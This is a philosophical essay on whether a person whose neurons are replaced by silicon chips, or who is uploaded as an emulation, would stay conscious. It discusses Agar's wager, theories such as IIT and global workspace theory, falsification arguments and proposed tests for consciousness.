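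### Deciding before the operation

The woman has to choose before she has any of this evidence. Chalmers says it is crucial to know beforehand whether the upload will be conscious. He thinks that even if he still existed in some sense without consciousness, it would be a "zombified existence", with much less meaning and value.

People eventually find out about most of their bad decisions, as when someone moves to a new city and is unhappy there. But if the operation ends the woman's consciousness, she won't find out, because she will no longer experience anything. If the chips are exact, a trial period with her neurons kept in reserve wouldn't help either, since she would return with the same memories whether or not she had been conscious on the chips.

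Chalmers expects the question to matter little in practice once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. Calling them zombies, he thinks, will seem like calling members of another ethnic group zombies. He may well be right about what people will think, but their confidence would grow in just the same way if uploading turned everyone into zombies, which he admits is logically possible.

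The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to make people laugh and cry and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) replies that Searle would expect the same of machines that have never had a conscious thought. An upload could even be sincere, in the sense that it wasn't aware of deceiving anyone. If someone challenged it, it would carry out the machine equivalent of looking inward and become even more convinced that it was conscious.

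### Agar's wager

Agar concludes that people who are unsure should refuse to upload. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that doubters should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the biological brain.

| | The upload is you and can think consciously | The upload can't think consciously |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with the enhancements a biological brain can take | You live, and avoid being dead |
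| You upload | You live longer, with far greater powers | You are dead |

The table leaves out the case in which the upload is conscious but is a different person. For someone who cares only about her own survival, that outcome may be as bad as death, even though the preservation premise would still be true.

Agar says that if someone is 80 per cent confident that computers can think, the remaining 20 per cent of doubt, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide anyone, because too many actions might. Agar accepts that a bare possibility of death isn't enough to make uploading irrational. The benefits of uploading are finite, unlike those of Pascal's heaven, so the probabilities matter.

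A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Let p be the chance that the upload is conscious and is you, U the value of the life it would have, and B the value of remaining biological. If death counts as zero, and only expected value matters, uploading is the better choice when

p × U > B

If p is 0.8, the uploaded life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the biological one. If it is worth only 1.1 times as much, p has to be above about 0.91. For a dying patient whose remaining biological life is worth a hundredth of the uploaded one, p only has to be above 0.01. Agar himself makes an exception for the terminally ill.

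Agar's 20 per cent doubt is therefore decisive only if uploading offers fairly little extra, and he gives reasons to think so. By the time anyone can upload, he expects medicine to be adding years to biological lives faster than people live through them. He also argues that each additional benefit matters less than the one before. Most people would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although each is worth $100,000 on average. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Levy replied that people who already had long, enhanced lives might see much more value in going further. This is a good reply because Agar's argument is about what such people should choose, though nobody can say how much value they would see.

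Faster thought, one of the expected benefits of uploading, may also increase the risk of losing consciousness. Kurzweil expects an upload to think up to millions of times faster than a brain. Agar points out that fast mental processes, such as those that let us catch a ball, tend to be unconscious, and wonders whether consciousness has a speed limit. Running the upload slowly would avoid this danger but give up much of the benefit. The evidence for a limit is thin, since those processes might be unconscious for some other reason. A functionalist would also expect an upload that kept the relative timing of its parts to just have faster experiences.

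In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar replied to Levy by arguing that p can't be very high. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he appealed to epistemic modesty: when informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should seriously consider that they may be right. He added that only someone who uploads could verify that uploads are conscious, and she would have to take the risk of uploading to find out.

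Agar also imagines an omniscient being who offers you a small sum of money if your philosophical views are true and kills you if they are false. He is fairly sure that physicalism is true but wouldn't take the bet. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this only restates the wager. The objection seems right, because even someone 99 per cent sure of physicalism would be foolish to risk death for a small sum.

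Disagreement among philosophers is a good reason for the woman not to put p close to 1, but it doesn't settle whether she should put it at 0.7 or 0.9. If she values the uploaded life at 1.25 times her biological one, she should refuse at 0.7 and accept at 0.9. To choose between those figures, she needs some reason to favour one account of what consciousness depends on.

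## What theories of consciousness say about a changed substrate

A correct theory of what consciousness depends on would give the woman the reason she needs. But there are hundreds of theories and no agreed way to test them against one another, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) complains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. The theories also disagree about her case, and a theory's answer can depend on details of the hardware that her behaviour would never reveal.

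We can therefore distinguish two versions of the operation. In one, the chips stay in her skull, connected as her neurons were. In the other, she becomes an upload, an emulation that runs on an ordinary computer and controls a robot body. We assume that she behaves exactly as before in both.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. On this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes. Suppose the woman is reading while some toast burns. If the signal stays within the parts of her brain that process smells, she doesn't notice it. If her brain broadcasts the signal widely, she can name the smell, remember the toaster and get up. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene defends, the broadcast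 is a sudden "ignition" of activity across neurons with long-range connections.

The verdict on the woman follows in three steps:

1. Information is conscious when a system broadcasts it widely enough for memory, planning and speech to use it.
2. An isomorph of her brain broadcasts the same information at the same moments, because its parts have the same effects on one another.
3. So the isomorph is conscious of whatever she would have been conscious of.

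The conclusion doesn't depend on what does the broadcasting, so it applies to both the chips and the emulation. Dehaene seems to accept this. According to *AI and Consciousness*, he and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make a self-driving car conscious.

But the experiments that support the theory used humans and other vertebrates, so Babic and Wilson's point about evidence from neurons applies to them. Every experiment so far would fit just as well if line 1 said that *neurons* must do the broadcasting. Without the functional reading, the theory doesn't imply that the woman stays conscious. Higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it, also imply that she stays conscious if they are read functionally, but the evidence for them doesn't show whether neurons are required either.

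### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, or IIT, starts from the observation that each experience is a unified whole. It measures how far a physical system works as a whole too. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take a set of connected elements in a particular state, and work out how likely each possible earlier and later state is, given the present one.
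2. Measure how much these probabilities differ from what they would be if the present state were unknown. The difference is the information the set generates.
3. Cut the set into parts and calculate how much of this information disappears.
4. Try every way of cutting it and keep the cut that loses the least. That loss is the integrated information, written Φ and pronounced "phi".

In a simplified example, two switches can each be at 0 or 1. Suppose each switch copies the *other's* previous position. If they are now at 1 and 0, they must have been at 0 and 1 a moment ago. That picks out one of four possibilities, which is 2 bits of information. Neither switch alone carries any information about its own past, so separating them loses both bits. Now suppose each switch copies its *own* previous position. Together they still carry 2 bits about their past, but each carries 1 bit alone, so separating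 them loses nothing and phi is zero.

According to IIT, a set of elements is conscious if it has more phi than any set it overlaps with. Tononi and his colleagues call such a set a complex, and they think the human brain contains a large one with high phi because its neurons have dense connections that loop back on themselves.

According to IIT, the material doesn't matter in itself. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. In *Consciousness* (2014), however, Tononi and Christof Koch consider a conventional computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny complexes with low phi, because each element in a digital circuit directly affects only a few others. The program makes no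 difference, because phi depends on what the transistors physically do to one another. They compare this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

So the emulation would have almost no consciousness, even though it copies every causal relation in her brain that the program represents. This contradicts organizational invariance, at least as Chalmers applies it to computers. It is less clear what IIT implies about the chips. Their connections match those of her neurons, but each chip is a small digital circuit. The answer depends on whether the whole network has more phi than the circuits inside it, and nobody can calculate that for a network so large.

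Some evidence for IIT comes from brains. When researchers disturb the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response tends to be more complex in people who are awake or dreaming than in people in a coma. The theory also has some odd consequences. Schwitzgebel mentions that, under IIT, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, and changing a single bit in a system's surroundings could make its consciousness appear or vanish.

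The pulse experiments don't support IIT's claim about computers. If engineers applied a simulated pulse to the emulation of the woman's brain, the simulated neurons would respond in the same complex way as her real ones. The test would give the same result for both, even though IIT implies that only her brain is conscious.

### A defender of IIT has the operation

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, uses neuron replacement to argue against this claim. Tiny devices in the subject's brain send each neuron's input to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them has moved there too. The physical feedback loops gradually disappear, and phi falls to almost nothing.

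Shanahan supposes that Tononi himself undergoes the procedure without knowing it. The resulting Twin Tononi goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that his neurons are inactive and that a digital simulation produces everything he says. He can refuse to believe the scan, accept that he is not conscious, or give up the claim that such a simulation can't be conscious. Shanahan expects him to give up the claim, since Tononi and Koch describe consciousness as "the one fact I am absolutely certain of".

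This is awkward for IIT, but it isn't evidence against it. A supporter can say that Twin Tononi reasons well from a false belief that he is conscious. The real Tononi would presumably give up the same claim if someone fooled him with a fake scan. So Twin Tononi's change of mind shows only that he believed the scan.

Shanahan then imagines torturing Twin Tononi, erasing his memory of it and switching him back to his neurons. According to IIT, nobody would have felt any pain. Shanahan predicts that even a supporter of IIT who was poor would refuse to go through this for $10,000. He is probably right, but a refusal needn't mean that the supporter secretly rejects IIT. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of it might still think a 1 per cent chance of feeling the torture wasn't worth the money.

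Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger. If IIT is true, a person is conscious because their brain has high phi, but high phi doesn't help cause them to say so. Shanahan imagines a system that measures its own phi and reports the result. If engineers replaced its parts with digital ones, it would correctly report that it was no longer conscious. People don't measure their own phi, so it is hard to see why Tononi has better grounds than his twin for claiming to be conscious.

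Shanahan admits that functionalism has a similar problem, because people can't observe the functional organisation of their own brains either. I think functionalists are somewhat better off, since that organisation does at least cause what people say about themselves, and if functionalism is true, no isomorph is wrong when it says it is conscious. Shanahan himself thinks "I am conscious" isn't a claim that needs evidence. He compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!" He thinks people should decide how to regard human-level AI after they have interacted with it. That doesn't help the woman much, because she has to decide before the operation.

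### Metabolism and the fine detail of neurons

Biological theorists doubt that either version of the operation would work. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson have argued that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Seth also emphasises that brains help keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating things such as heart rate and temperature. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that metabolism may matter to the mind because cells depend on the constant motion of molecules in water, and electronic circuits work very differently.

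The woman with chips in her skull is a difficult case for these views because her body is still alive and repairs itself, but her chips don't. She may well be conscious if consciousness requires a living organism, but she isn't if it requires living brain tissue. The emulation in a robot body meets neither requirement, so it isn't conscious on these views.

Schwitzgebel objects that defenders of autopoiesis describe its attractions without explaining why a system that lacks it couldn't be conscious. He adds that a machine might be autopoietic. A solar-powered robot could look for energy, discard its faulty parts and build new ones, though it wouldn't rebuild itself molecule by molecule as a cell does.

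Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further than Seth and argue that any conscious subject must have a living, metabolising body. Their argument assumes the metaphysical view that experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. They accept that empirical data alone can't settle which metaphysics is right, so their argument won't persuade anyone who starts from a different one.

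Rosa Cao doubts that a brain can be copied exactly in silicon. She points to the timing of signals, the effects of nitric oxide, the chemicals in the blood and the influence of glial cells. All of these affect what a neuron does, so they are part of its function. If she is right, there may be no silicon isomorph of a brain at all. This objection is different from the claim that a silicon isomorph would lack consciousness because it wasn't alive.

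*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses critics of the "Neuron Doctrine", the assumption that only the firing of neurons matters for cognition and consciousness. It suggests that their criticism might limit which algorithms could produce consciousness without ruling out digital consciousness. Functionalists can reply that engineers should copy more detail, such as by simulating nitric oxide if it matters.

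This reply works better for the emulation than for the chips. A chip next to a living neuron would have to release nitric oxide and respond to changes in the blood. In a complete emulation, the neighbouring neurons are simulated too, so the program only has to calculate how the gas would affect them. Cao's details may therefore make replacing neurons one at a time harder than copying the whole brain at once. But someone who thinks consciousness needs the real chemistry, or the real causal structure of the hardware, won't accept a calculation as a substitute.

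*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The functional part of a theory specifies which roles a system must fill, and any physical requirements specify what can fill them. For example, if consciousness depends on a certain kind of electromagnetic field, a nonbiological machine that generated such a field might be conscious. Biological theorists who accept this should identify which feature of neurons matters for consciousness, so that engineers can try to reproduce it.

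Functionalists can also deny that every detail matters. People remain conscious through fevers, after several cups of coffee and as some of their neurons die, so consciousness must tolerate some variation in how neurons work. Schwitzgebel's point about other intelligent species also supports this, because they probably don't share the finest details of our neurobiology. If they are conscious, consciousness can't require those details. But he allows that evolution might always produce brains with some crucial feature that silicon lacks.

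If Cao is right and the woman's chips are only approximate copies, Chalmers's reasoning about Joe doesn't cover her, which weakens the continuity argument. She would need a separate reason to think that the missing details don't matter for consciousness. But her reports could be informative, as in the Chip Test. If the chips left out nitric oxide and she complained that the world seemed flat and distant, that might be evidence that something had gone wrong with her experience.

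### Combining the verdicts

The table shows what follows from each account of what consciousness requires.

| What consciousness requires | Chips in her skull | Emulation in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wide broadcast of information, in any material | Conscious | Conscious |
| High phi in the hardware | Depends on how the chips work | Little or no consciousness |
| A living organism | Probably conscious | Not conscious |
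| Living brain tissue | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| The right fine-grained function, in any material | Conscious if the chips copy enough detail | Conscious if the program copies enough detail |

Someone who can't choose between these accounts can average over them. Suppose the woman gives them probabilities of 40, 20, 10, 20 and 10 per cent, from top to bottom. To keep the sum simple, she treats "probably" as certain, "little or no" as none, and each "depends" or "if" as an even chance. The chance that she would be conscious with the chips is then

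0.40 + (0.20 × 0.5) + 0.10 + 0 + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.65

and for the emulation it is

0.40 + 0 + 0 + 0 + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.45

These weights are invented, but they show that the choice of hardware can matter a great deal even when behaviour stays the same. If she is also sure that she would be the same person, then by the calculation from Agar's wager she should accept the chips only if the new life is worth more than about 1.5 times her biological one. The threshold for the emulation is about 2.2 times.

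### Testing a theory against reports

Better evidence for one of the theories would change those weights. A large experiment compared IIT with global workspace theory in human brains, but it didn't settle the dispute, and Hoel notes that it led to accusations of pseudoscience. Even clear evidence for global workspace theory would have left open whether neurons have to do the broadcasting. The obvious next step would be to test the theories on a system whose substrate has changed.

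Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, explain why this is so difficult. They divide a test into the following parts:

- An experimenter examines a physical system and obtains a set of data, *o*.
- Some of the data, *oᵢ*, describe what is happening inside the system. These are the internal observables, such as a brain scan.
- Other data, *oᵣ*, record what the system says or does.
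- A theory uses the internal observables to predict which experiences the system could be having. The prediction is *pred(o)*.
- The experimenter uses the report to infer which experience it is having. The inference is *inf(o)*.

The test counts against the theory when the inferred experience isn't among the predicted ones:

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

For example, the theory might predict from a scan that someone is seeing a cat, while she says she is seeing a dog. Then either the theory is wrong or the experimenter was wrong to rely on her report.

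Kleiner and Hoel then suppose that predictions and inferences are *independent*, meaning that someone could change the internal observables without changing the report. They call such a change a substitution if the theory's predictions before and after it are incompatible. The woman's brain and its emulation are an example. Suppose both are looking at a ripe tomato.

| | Her brain | The emulation |
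|---|---|---|
| Internal observables | Dense feedback between neurons | Digital circuits with few direct connections |
| Report | "I see red" | "I see red" |
| Inference from the report | Seeing red | Seeing red |
| IIT's prediction | Seeing red | No experience of red |

IIT's prediction matches the inference for the brain but not for the emulation. If the emulation's report is reliable, IIT is false. Global workspace theory predicts that both see red, so its predictions match the inferences for this pair. But its prediction would not match the inference for a giant lookup table that listed the right response to every possible input and had no workspace.

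Kleiner and Hoel prove that if a theory's predictions are independent, in general, of the reports used to test them, then either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false. This applies to any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions. Nobody has to build the substitute system, because the theory already makes the wrong prediction about it.

The first possibility means only that, for every report, there is at least one system for which the inference would be wrong. A defender of IIT can accept this and still say that the report "I see red" is reliable from a brain but not from a computer.

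Kleiner and Hoel object to relying only on human reports. Researchers who did so would have to believe a theory that predicted an octopus was not in pain, even if the octopus behaved as if it were. Substitutions could also arise even among humans, because experimenters might be able to change what happens inside a human brain without changing the report, for instance with magnetic stimulation.

These are good reasons not to dismiss every nonhuman report, but engineers built the exact copy of the woman's brain to give the same answers as her brain, and nobody did this with the octopus. Whether or not researchers trust the copy's reports, they have settled the question of substrate before the experiment begins. If they trust the reports, they have to reject every theory on which the copy isn't conscious, and if they don't, the reports can't count against those theories.

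### The unfolding argument

Kleiner and Hoel generalised an earlier argument against IIT. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without it. In a network with feedback, the state at each step depends on the previous state. Engineers could instead build a separate copy of the network for each step and connect the copies in a row, so that signals only travel forwards. For any fixed number of steps, the row gives the same outputs as the original network.

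IIT assigns zero phi to the unfolded network because it has no feedback, however high the original's phi was. Lamme's recurrent processing theory also requires feedback for consciousness. Since the two networks behave identically, no experiment that relies on behaviour could show that one was conscious and the other wasn't. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

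Hanson and Walker's *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) illustrates the problem with an electronic tollbooth that counts in cycles of eight. One version of its circuit has feedback and the other doesn't, but both produce the same outputs. Nobody thinks a tollbooth is conscious, but the example is useful because both circuits are small enough to analyse completely.

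Some defenders of IIT answer that the theory rests on first-person experience, not on behaviour. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that this undermines IIT, because the theory takes its axioms from reports of experience, and we can't trust those reports if phi has no effect on what people report. Tononi could say that his axioms come from his own experience and not from reports of it, but he would need other people's reports to show that the axioms hold for them too.

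The argument may not apply to a living brain. Hoel cites a result by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that fixed networks without feedback can't replace every network that has feedback and keeps changing its connections as it learns. Human brains learn, so an unfolded copy of the woman's brain might behave like her for a short time, then stop matching her as she learned.

### Theories that can't fail

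A theory can avoid substitutions by tying its predictions to reports. If it holds that being conscious of something *is* having the information available to report, then the report data always determine the prediction, and the two can never conflict. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependence* and prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. They think strict dependence arguably applies to global workspace theory. Daniel Dennett, for example, interprets global accessibility as consciousness itself rather than a cause of it.

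Substitutions therefore count against any theory whose predictions can vary while reports stay the same, but if a theory's predictions can't vary in this way, no experiment can test it.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that under many functionalist theories, a change inside a system doesn't always change what the theory predicts. For example, two tollbooth circuits might store the same count differently, one as 100 and the other as 111. A functionalist who cares only about the role the state plays will make the same prediction for both.

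Hoel answers replies of this sort by arguing that if a theory's predictions are the same for every system with the same inputs and outputs, the theory is about behaviour and no experiment can test it. He supports this with a proof that uses the shortest possible program for producing a given set of outputs. If a theory makes a different prediction for that program than for a longer one with the same outputs, the substitution counts against the theory. If it always makes the same prediction for both, the details of the longer program don't affect its predictions.

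This is a serious objection to functionalism as a testable theory, but an untestable theory could still be true. Hoel openly assumes that such theories are false, because otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. The objection also doesn't favour biology over functionalism in the woman's case. A theory on which only neurons can be conscious makes different predictions about her brain and an exact silicon copy, even though their reports would be the same.

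### Possible ways out

Kleiner and Hoel compare consciousness with temperature. A physicist can predict the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction with a thermometer. Consciousness has no equivalent of a thermometer. A brain scan and a subject's report of their experience both come from the same physical system, and neither measures experience directly.

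They hope for theories whose predictions depend partly, but not completely, on the same facts as reports do. Hoel proposes one based on continual learning. Lookup tables and fixed networks can imitate a person's present behaviour, but they don't learn as the person does. He argues that if a theory makes consciousness depend on learning, it could avoid both sides of the dilemma. It would also count against today's large language models being conscious, because their connections stay fixed after release.

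On a theory like this, a frozen upload that could never learn would be unlikely to be conscious. But the woman's chips would change with experience just as her neurons would have. Her reports would fit a theory that requires learning, whatever the material, as well as they would fit one that requires learning in neurons.

The other way out is to suppose that experience affects the physical world in ways that physics alone wouldn't predict. An unconscious chip that matched everything physics predicted about a neuron might then behave differently from a real neuron in a working brain. Neuroscientists have no evidence of such an effect, and most assume that there isn't one, but a replacement experiment could detect it. If a chip copied every known physical process in a neuron and still didn't do the same job, engineers would first suspect that they had missed a physical process. They would have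 a reason to think that experience made the difference only after ruling that out.

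## Extending signs of consciousness from humans to other materials

Doctors have to judge whether unresponsive patients with brain injuries are conscious before theorists agree on a theory of consciousness. They look for markers, which are observable features that accompany consciousness in healthy people. Finding a marker is evidence that the patient is conscious, whichever theory is true. If doctors can extend markers from healthy people to unresponsive patients, perhaps researchers could extend them to the woman with the silicon brain.

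In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) describe how signs of consciousness in humans might be extended to other materials. They call a procedure that looks for phenomenal consciousness a C-test. In one C-test, an unresponsive patient lies in a brain scanner while someone asks her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home. She passes if her brain activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same. In another, researchers check whether she breathes in less through her nose when a smell replaces plain air. In a third, she hears several sequences of sounds that all end with an odd note, then one that doesn't, and researchers look for a brain response to the change in the pattern across sequences.

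### How the tests differ

Bayne and colleagues classify C-tests along four dimensions:

- The target population is the kind of system the test applies to, such as humans, mammals or AI.
- Specificity is high when few unconscious systems pass.
- Sensitivity is high when few conscious systems fail.
- Rational confidence is how well the evidence supports the figures for specificity and sensitivity.

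A patient who imagines tennis on request is very probably conscious. A patient who doesn't may still be conscious but deaf, or unable to understand the request, so the test has high specificity in humans but lower sensitivity. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the reverse holds for some AI systems, which might follow commands whether or not they are conscious. Researchers therefore have to work out a test's specificity again for each population.

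A pass multiplies the odds that someone is conscious by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 30 per cent of conscious patients pass the tennis test and 1 per cent of unconscious ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a patient is conscious by 30. But the woman with exact chips is equally likely to pass whether or not she is conscious, so a pass doesn't change the odds and is no more informative than her reports.

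She might also fail the test for a reason unrelated to consciousness. Hospital scanners usually track blood flow, and her chips may not need blood. Bayne and colleagues advise first asking whether a test suits the system, since that affects whether failing it is informative. Engineers could adapt the scanner test to read activity directly from the chips, but they would then need a reason to trust the adapted version.

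### Validating a test without knowing the answer

Nobody can check a C-test against a list of which systems are really conscious. Bayne and colleagues consider three ways round this problem.

The redeployment strategy treats a new test as a variant of one that people already accept. Doctors accept that a patient who moves her hand on request is conscious, so they should also accept that a patient who only imagines moving on request is conscious. This seems reasonable when both patients have human brains, but the strategy can't justify using a test outside the population where the accepted version works. Suppose a woman whose substrate has changed can raise her hand when her husband asks her to. To count this as a sign of consciousness, as they would in an ordinary patient, doctors would have to assume that the change of substrate made no difference.

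In the theory-based strategy, researchers use a theory of consciousness to judge which tests for consciousness (C-tests) are good. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, most of them developed with adult humans in mind. The strategy also risks circularity, because researchers need C-tests to decide which theory to believe.

Bayne and colleagues prefer the third approach, which they call the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a group of things that share an underlying nature. Gold is the standard example. People once recognised gold by its colour and weight, then chemists learned that gold atoms have 79 protons. This let them reject yellow minerals that only looked like gold, and recognise gold dissolved in acid, which looks nothing like a gold ring. Applied to consciousness, the reasoning goes like this:

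1. In healthy adults, several markers tend to appear and disappear together, such as speech about experience, following commands and a complex brain response to a magnetic pulse.
2. A single underlying mechanism is the best explanation of why they do.
3. Researchers look for this mechanism and stop trusting markers that turn out to track it badly.
4. If another system has the same mechanism, that is a reason to think it is conscious, even if some of the usual markers are missing.

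The history of the thermometer shows how such a process can start without a reliable measure. The first thermometer makers had no better instrument to check theirs against. As *AI and Consciousness* explains, following the historian Hasok Chang, they began with how hot things felt and found that things that felt hotter generally made fluids expand more. They could then use the fluids to correct their sense of touch. A lukewarm object feels cold to a hand that has just been in warm water, but the fluid shows that the object's temperature hasn't changed.

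Bayne and colleagues want consciousness science to extend its tests outwards in the same way. Researchers would start with people who can report their experiences and find which tests give matching results. They would then try those tests on similar groups, such as sleepers, unresponsive patients, infants and closely related animals, and add new tests where necessary. The results would change how much they trust each test, even in ordinary adults. They would move on to stranger systems only after this. At every stage they would compare several tests, because different tests are less likely to produce the same error.

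The strategy could fail if consciousness isn't one natural kind. Schwitzgebel compares this to the discovery that air is a mixture of gases. He thinks even such a failure would teach us something. But he also thinks success is far off at best, and that people will build AI systems whose consciousness is disputed long before we reach it.

### Where the changed system belongs

To use the strategy, researchers have to decide which systems are neighbours. Bayne and colleagues point out that newborn babies may be closer to adults than octopuses are on one measure and further away on another. The woman is an extreme case. She is closer to her former self than any baby is in what she can do and how her brain processes information, but further away than an octopus in what her brain is made of, since an octopus at least has neurons.

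Gradual replacement seems to offer an ideal series of cases, each only slightly different from the last. Researchers could test a patient when chips had replaced 1 per cent of her neurons, then 2 per cent, and so on. If the tests still agreed with one another at every stage, researchers might conclude that the tests were reliable for silicon too.

Agreement between tests adds evidence only when their errors are independent. Exact chip replacements copy everything the tests measure, so the tests would give the same results whether or not the being was still conscious. More agreement would therefore add no evidence, as with repeated reports in the Chip Test.

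The exercise would be more useful if the chips copied the neurons inexactly. Suppose that after a surgeon replaced 20 per cent of a patient's neurons with such chips, she still followed commands but her brain's response to a pulse became much simpler. Following commands and having a complex response go together in healthy people, so something must have disturbed whatever normally links them. By looking for the fault, the team would learn a good deal about which parts of the brain's organisation belong together, although they still wouldn't know what an exact copy felt.

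### The same mechanism in another material

Temperature is the same property in a gas and in a metal, although the two are made of different atoms. Jade, however, is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people gave one name because they look alike. Chips might have consciousness if it is like temperature, but if it is like jadeite, a silicon brain might resemble a conscious brain without being conscious.

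Experiments on humans can narrow down which features matter for consciousness. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave volunteers one of three anaesthetics and disturbed their brains with magnetic pulses. Under propofol and xenon the brain's response became simple, and the volunteers reported no experiences when they woke. Under ketamine the response stayed complex, and they described long, vivid dreams. Xenon and ketamine both block the same type of receptor, so the complexity of the brain's response matched the reports better than the type of receptor blocked did. This is modest evidence that the mechanism of consciousness is a pattern of activity that chips might reproduce. However, the volunteers could have forgotten some experiences, and the study tested only brains made of neurons.

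A functionalist can argue that the woman has the mechanism. The organisation of a human brain explains why people can talk about their experience, follow instructions and learn, and why they lose these abilities together under propofol. The woman's chips have the same organisation, which explains the same abilities in her. The explanation needn't mention what the parts are made of, just as an explanation of why hot things expand needn't mention a particular metal.

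This is the best argument the natural-kind strategy can offer her, but its one weak step is the assumption that the mechanism that produces the *markers* of consciousness also produces experience. The assumption is harmless in humans, because whatever produces experience is present too, but the chips might produce the markers without experience. A biological theorist can agree that organisation explains everything she says and does, and still think that experience also needs living cells.

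Bayne and colleagues discuss the related problem that consciousness might depend on one kind of mechanism in humans and a different kind elsewhere. Their strategy starts from humans, so it would struggle to recognise the second kind. They reply that any investigation has to start from agreed cases, and that nobody yet has evidence of more than one kind. That is fair, but the strategy still couldn't show that the chips were unconscious if they lacked the human mechanism.

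We also don't know how fine-grained the mechanism is. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, leaves out too much. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how a neuron fires and switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing the map. Mandelbaum concludes that a functionalist may have to look for the relevant functions below the level of neurons, perhaps far below.

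If he is right, Rosa Cao's doubts about exact chips are also a problem for the natural-kind strategy, because chips that left out the relevant chemistry would lack the mechanism. Supporters of an emulation would have to explain why calculating the effects of serotonin counts as having the same mechanism as a brain that contains serotonin.

### Block's harder problem

Ned Block argued in 2002 that we may have no possible ground for an answer in cases like this. His example was the android Commander Data, who is only a superficial isomorph of a human. Block assumed that consciousness has a scientific nature, and that the word "conscious" doesn't simply mean "having the right functions". He then reasoned as follows:

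1. Data behaves as we do, which gives us a reason to think he is conscious.
2. We normally trust this reason because we suppose that similar behaviour has similar causes.
3. The causes of Data's behaviour are physically very different from ours, so the reason loses its force.
4. The physical difference doesn't show that he is unconscious either, because consciousness might have more than one physical basis.
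5. Learning the physical basis of human consciousness wouldn't help. Data lacks that basis, and we would still have to find out whether his own basis is another one.

Block concluded that we have no conception of what would justify believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't. This claim is stronger than saying that we don't have the evidence yet, because people who lack evidence can still know what kind of evidence would help.

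The woman is a better candidate for consciousness than Data because she shares our organisation down to single neurons. If scientists found that the mechanism of human consciousness was a pattern at that level, she would have that pattern and he might not. But Block could still ask how they knew the pattern was enough on its own, since every human who has it also has neurons.

Scientists often extend conclusions to places they have never sampled. Nobody has put a thermometer into the centre of the Sun, yet physicists are confident that it is hot because physics explains why moving particles have the effects we associate with heat, and that explanation applies to the Sun as well as to a kettle. Nobody can explain in this way why brain activity comes with experience. Until someone can, it is hard to answer Block by pointing to similar inferences in the rest of science.

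### McClelland's agnosticism

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, turns the lack of an explanation into an argument about AI. It runs roughly like this:

1. A verdict on whether an AI is conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, not on intuition, dogma or speculation.
2. The scientific evidence about consciousness comes from living organisms.
3. Without a deep explanation of why their brain activity comes with experience, this evidence can't show which features of organisms an AI would also need.
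4. So nobody can justify the verdict that such an AI is conscious, or the verdict that it isn't.

Even if experiments proved that people are conscious of whatever enters a global workspace, they couldn't show whether a workspace is enough for consciousness on its own or only inside a living organism, because every subject would be a living organism with a workspace. More experiments on organisms would have the same limitation, which is why McClelland calls the problem an epistemic wall.

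According to the University of Cambridge, where McClelland works, he criticises believers in artificial consciousness and sceptics alike for going beyond the evidence.

One objection to McClelland's argument is that it would make us agnostic about animals too. He accepts cautious verdicts about other animals because they are organisms like us, so we don't have to extend the evidence from humans as far. Another objection is that common sense can settle the matter without science. McClelland relies on common sense himself when he says that his cat is conscious. But he replies that common sense evolved in a world without artificial minds, so we have no reason to trust it about them.

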